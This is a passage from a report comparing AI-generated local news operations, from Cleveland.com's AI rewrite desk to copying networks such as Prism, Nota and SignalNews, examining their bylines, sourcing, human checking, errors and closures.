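At Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer, AI drafts articles from the notes of reporters who have done the interviews themselves. Chris Quinn, the editor, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and hired Joshua Newman the following January. Reporters send Newman their material, he uses a version of ChatGPT to turn it into an article, and then he and the reporter both check it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

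The second check is stronger than any of Nota's because the reporter knows what people said. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, said that the AI makes errors, most often in quotes, but that none had reached publication. The software made these errors even though it had the reporter's own notes. Newman had been producing stories this way for only about six weeks, and newspapers often learn of mistakes from readers, so Atassi's claim that no errors were published needs a longer test.

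Atassi said reporters were writing as many stories as before and had gained a day a week for reporting. One of them, Hannah Drown, used the time to visit and listen to families in rural Lorain County whose farmland the state wanted for industry. Nota used similar software to produce more stories with fewer people, but Quinn said he did not plan to cut staff or increase output.

Other journalists criticised the desk harshly. A HuffPost editor said that any editor who wanted to take writing away from reporters should resign. The American Press Institute praised Quinn's openness, but said he had not explained how AI made the journalism better. Journalists at McClatchy, which owns The Kansas City Star, also protested over their company's AI plans, which include a tool that puts their bylines on AI-generated articles, according to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*.

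The newspaper discloses less about AI on individual articles than Prism did. A story normally carries only the reporter's name. If the reporter did little more than forward a press release, the byline also includes the "Advance Local Express Desk", a name that doesn't mention AI either. Quinn, who has written to readers about the desk, compared AI to Microsoft Excel and said nobody discloses the use of a spreadsheet. The comparison is weak because AI, unlike a spreadsheet, can invent quotes. But the byline belongs to someone who did the reporting and can answer for it, which was never true of the names on Prism's articles.

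### The six cases side by side

| | Prism | Nota News | Chapin's sites | SignalNews | Citizen Portal | Cleveland rewrite desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Prism Media, Tel Aviv | Nota, an AI company | Drew Chapin, Philadelphia | People linked to XPR Media, Florida | Paul Allen's company | Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer |
| Number of sites | More than 200, of which 84 covered counties | 11 | 17 | 182 | One national site, plus 45 Daily News papers | One newsroom |
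| Source of the facts | Mostly other outlets; some public sources | Public material and other outlets | Other outlets | Other outlets | Public meetings and documents | Its own reporters; some press releases and transcripts |
| Bylines | About 40 AI personas | Its human editors | Invented reporters | "SignalNewsAI" | Desk names at Daily News | The reporter, sometimes with a desk |
| Credit and links | Usually photo captions at most | None for the copied stories | None reported | Link to the original | Points to the meeting video in at least one article | Seldom needed |
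| Human checking | None of individual articles | A quick look by one editor | None reported | None reported | Up to the editor at Daily News, if there is one | Rewrite specialist and reporter |
| Purpose | Advertising income | Testing and showing its software, by its own account | Search rankings | A local news platform; income undecided | Public information; fees and subscriptions at Daily News | More time for reporting |
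| Outcome | Offline since August 2026 | Closed on 31 March 2026 | Offline since spring 2026 | Still growing in November 2026 | Still growing in December 2026 | Still running in February 2026 |
| Main account | Interlochen Public Radio | Poynter | The Florida Trib | Hagi | Columbia Journalism Review | Columbia Journalism Review |

### Which features go with harm

All four networks that drew on other outlets' reporting have a documented case of copying, an error or both. This is partly true by definition, because taking someone's work without credit is itself the harm. Factual errors are a better test of the other features, and reporters found them at Prism, Nota and SignalNews. The Trib complained that the South Florida Standard's reporters were fake and its stories stolen, but did not list any false statements in the articles.

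Human involvement did not prevent errors at Nota. Rodríguez looked over his articles, but he had not attended the meetings or spoken to the people in them, so he had little to check the text against except the article he was copying. Drown could spot a wrong quote from a farmer because she had been there. An editor who was not there can still check a summary against a recording, as Ramos's method allowed, but that takes much longer than 20 minutes.

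Fake reporters are not always a reliable sign of trouble, since sites without them also had problems. Nota copied dozens of stories under real people's names, and SignalNews garbled one under a byline that disclosed the use of AI. Invented names mainly made it harder to find out who was responsible. Connecting the South Florida Standard to Chapin required help from a podcast producer and a professor with two decades of web development experience, while Axios could email Nota's chief executive.

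Prism wanted advertising income, Nota was promoting its software, and Chapin was trying to influence search results, but all three found that rewriting existing articles was the cheapest way to fill a site. All three also called their projects experiments. Chapin and Nota's Brandau did so after reporters had begun asking questions, and Prism did so in its closing message.

### Is a link to the original enough?

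A link credits the original reporters, and missing credit was much of what journalists objected to at Nota. Daniel Woodruff, the Utah television reporter behind the old day care story, said it would be nice for any outlet to credit the journalists who did the work. A link also lets readers check a summary. Anyone who clicked through from SignalNews would have learned at once that Bridgewater was a town and had bought the cars.

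The link does much less for the original outlet's income. Straight Arrow describes the same problem with Google's AI summaries, which let people get the gist of an article without visiting the site that reported it. Nobody has published figures on how many SignalNews readers click through. The link is likely to help the newspaper least when the summary is accurate and clear, because readers then have less reason to click. A headline and one sentence would give them more reason to visit.

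A link also doesn't give permission to use a photograph or make a rewrite faithful to its source. Prism's article on drum latency named digitalDrummer as its source but drew conclusions that the magazine had not reached. The link on SignalNews is an improvement on Prism's photo captions, but Armstrong's newspaper paid for the reporting and the picture and got at most a few visits in return.

### Closures, and the sites nobody has exposed

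Two of the four rewriting networks, which had 28 sites in total, closed only after reporters contacted the people who ran them. Prism may be a third, but it never gave a reason for closing. SignalNews stayed online after Hagi's questions. None of the four is known to have found its own copying before an outsider pointed it out. The copying at Nota had gone on since October and ended within five days of an email from Axios.

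These cases are a biased sample of AI-written local news. Reporters tend to discover a site because it has copied their work, used a colleague's name or made errors in a story they know well. They are therefore much more likely to expose a network that copies from active newsrooms than one that rewrites press releases in a county without reporters. Sites that make few mistakes also get less attention. The four networks are useful as examples of how copying happens, but they can't be used to estimate what share of AI local news sites copy.

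Some less notorious projects work quite differently. The Spy, a group of local news sites on Maryland's Eastern Shore, uses AI to summarise recordings of public meetings. According to its *Publisher Notes*, a writer then checks the names, facts and quotes against the recording or transcript. No outsider seems to have tested this account.

South Shore News publishes AI-generated stories about government meetings in 19 communities south of Boston and had 350 paying subscribers by June 2026. Kennedy (2026), who writes about local news on the blog Media Nation, called this "just appalling" and argued that such coverage undermines people who are trying to do the job properly. The site's founder and editor, Justin Evans, also sits on the select board, or town council, of Whitman, which is an obvious conflict of interest for a publisher of local government news. Still, the subscriptions show that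 some readers think the summaries are worth paying for, and no one has shown the same for Prism.

Other sites are too new to judge. The Colorado Crier, which published its first story in the state on 27 November, uses AI and doesn't name anyone responsible for the site. It did ask at least one state agency for permission to republish its press releases. No Michigan newsroom is known to have received a similar request from Prism.
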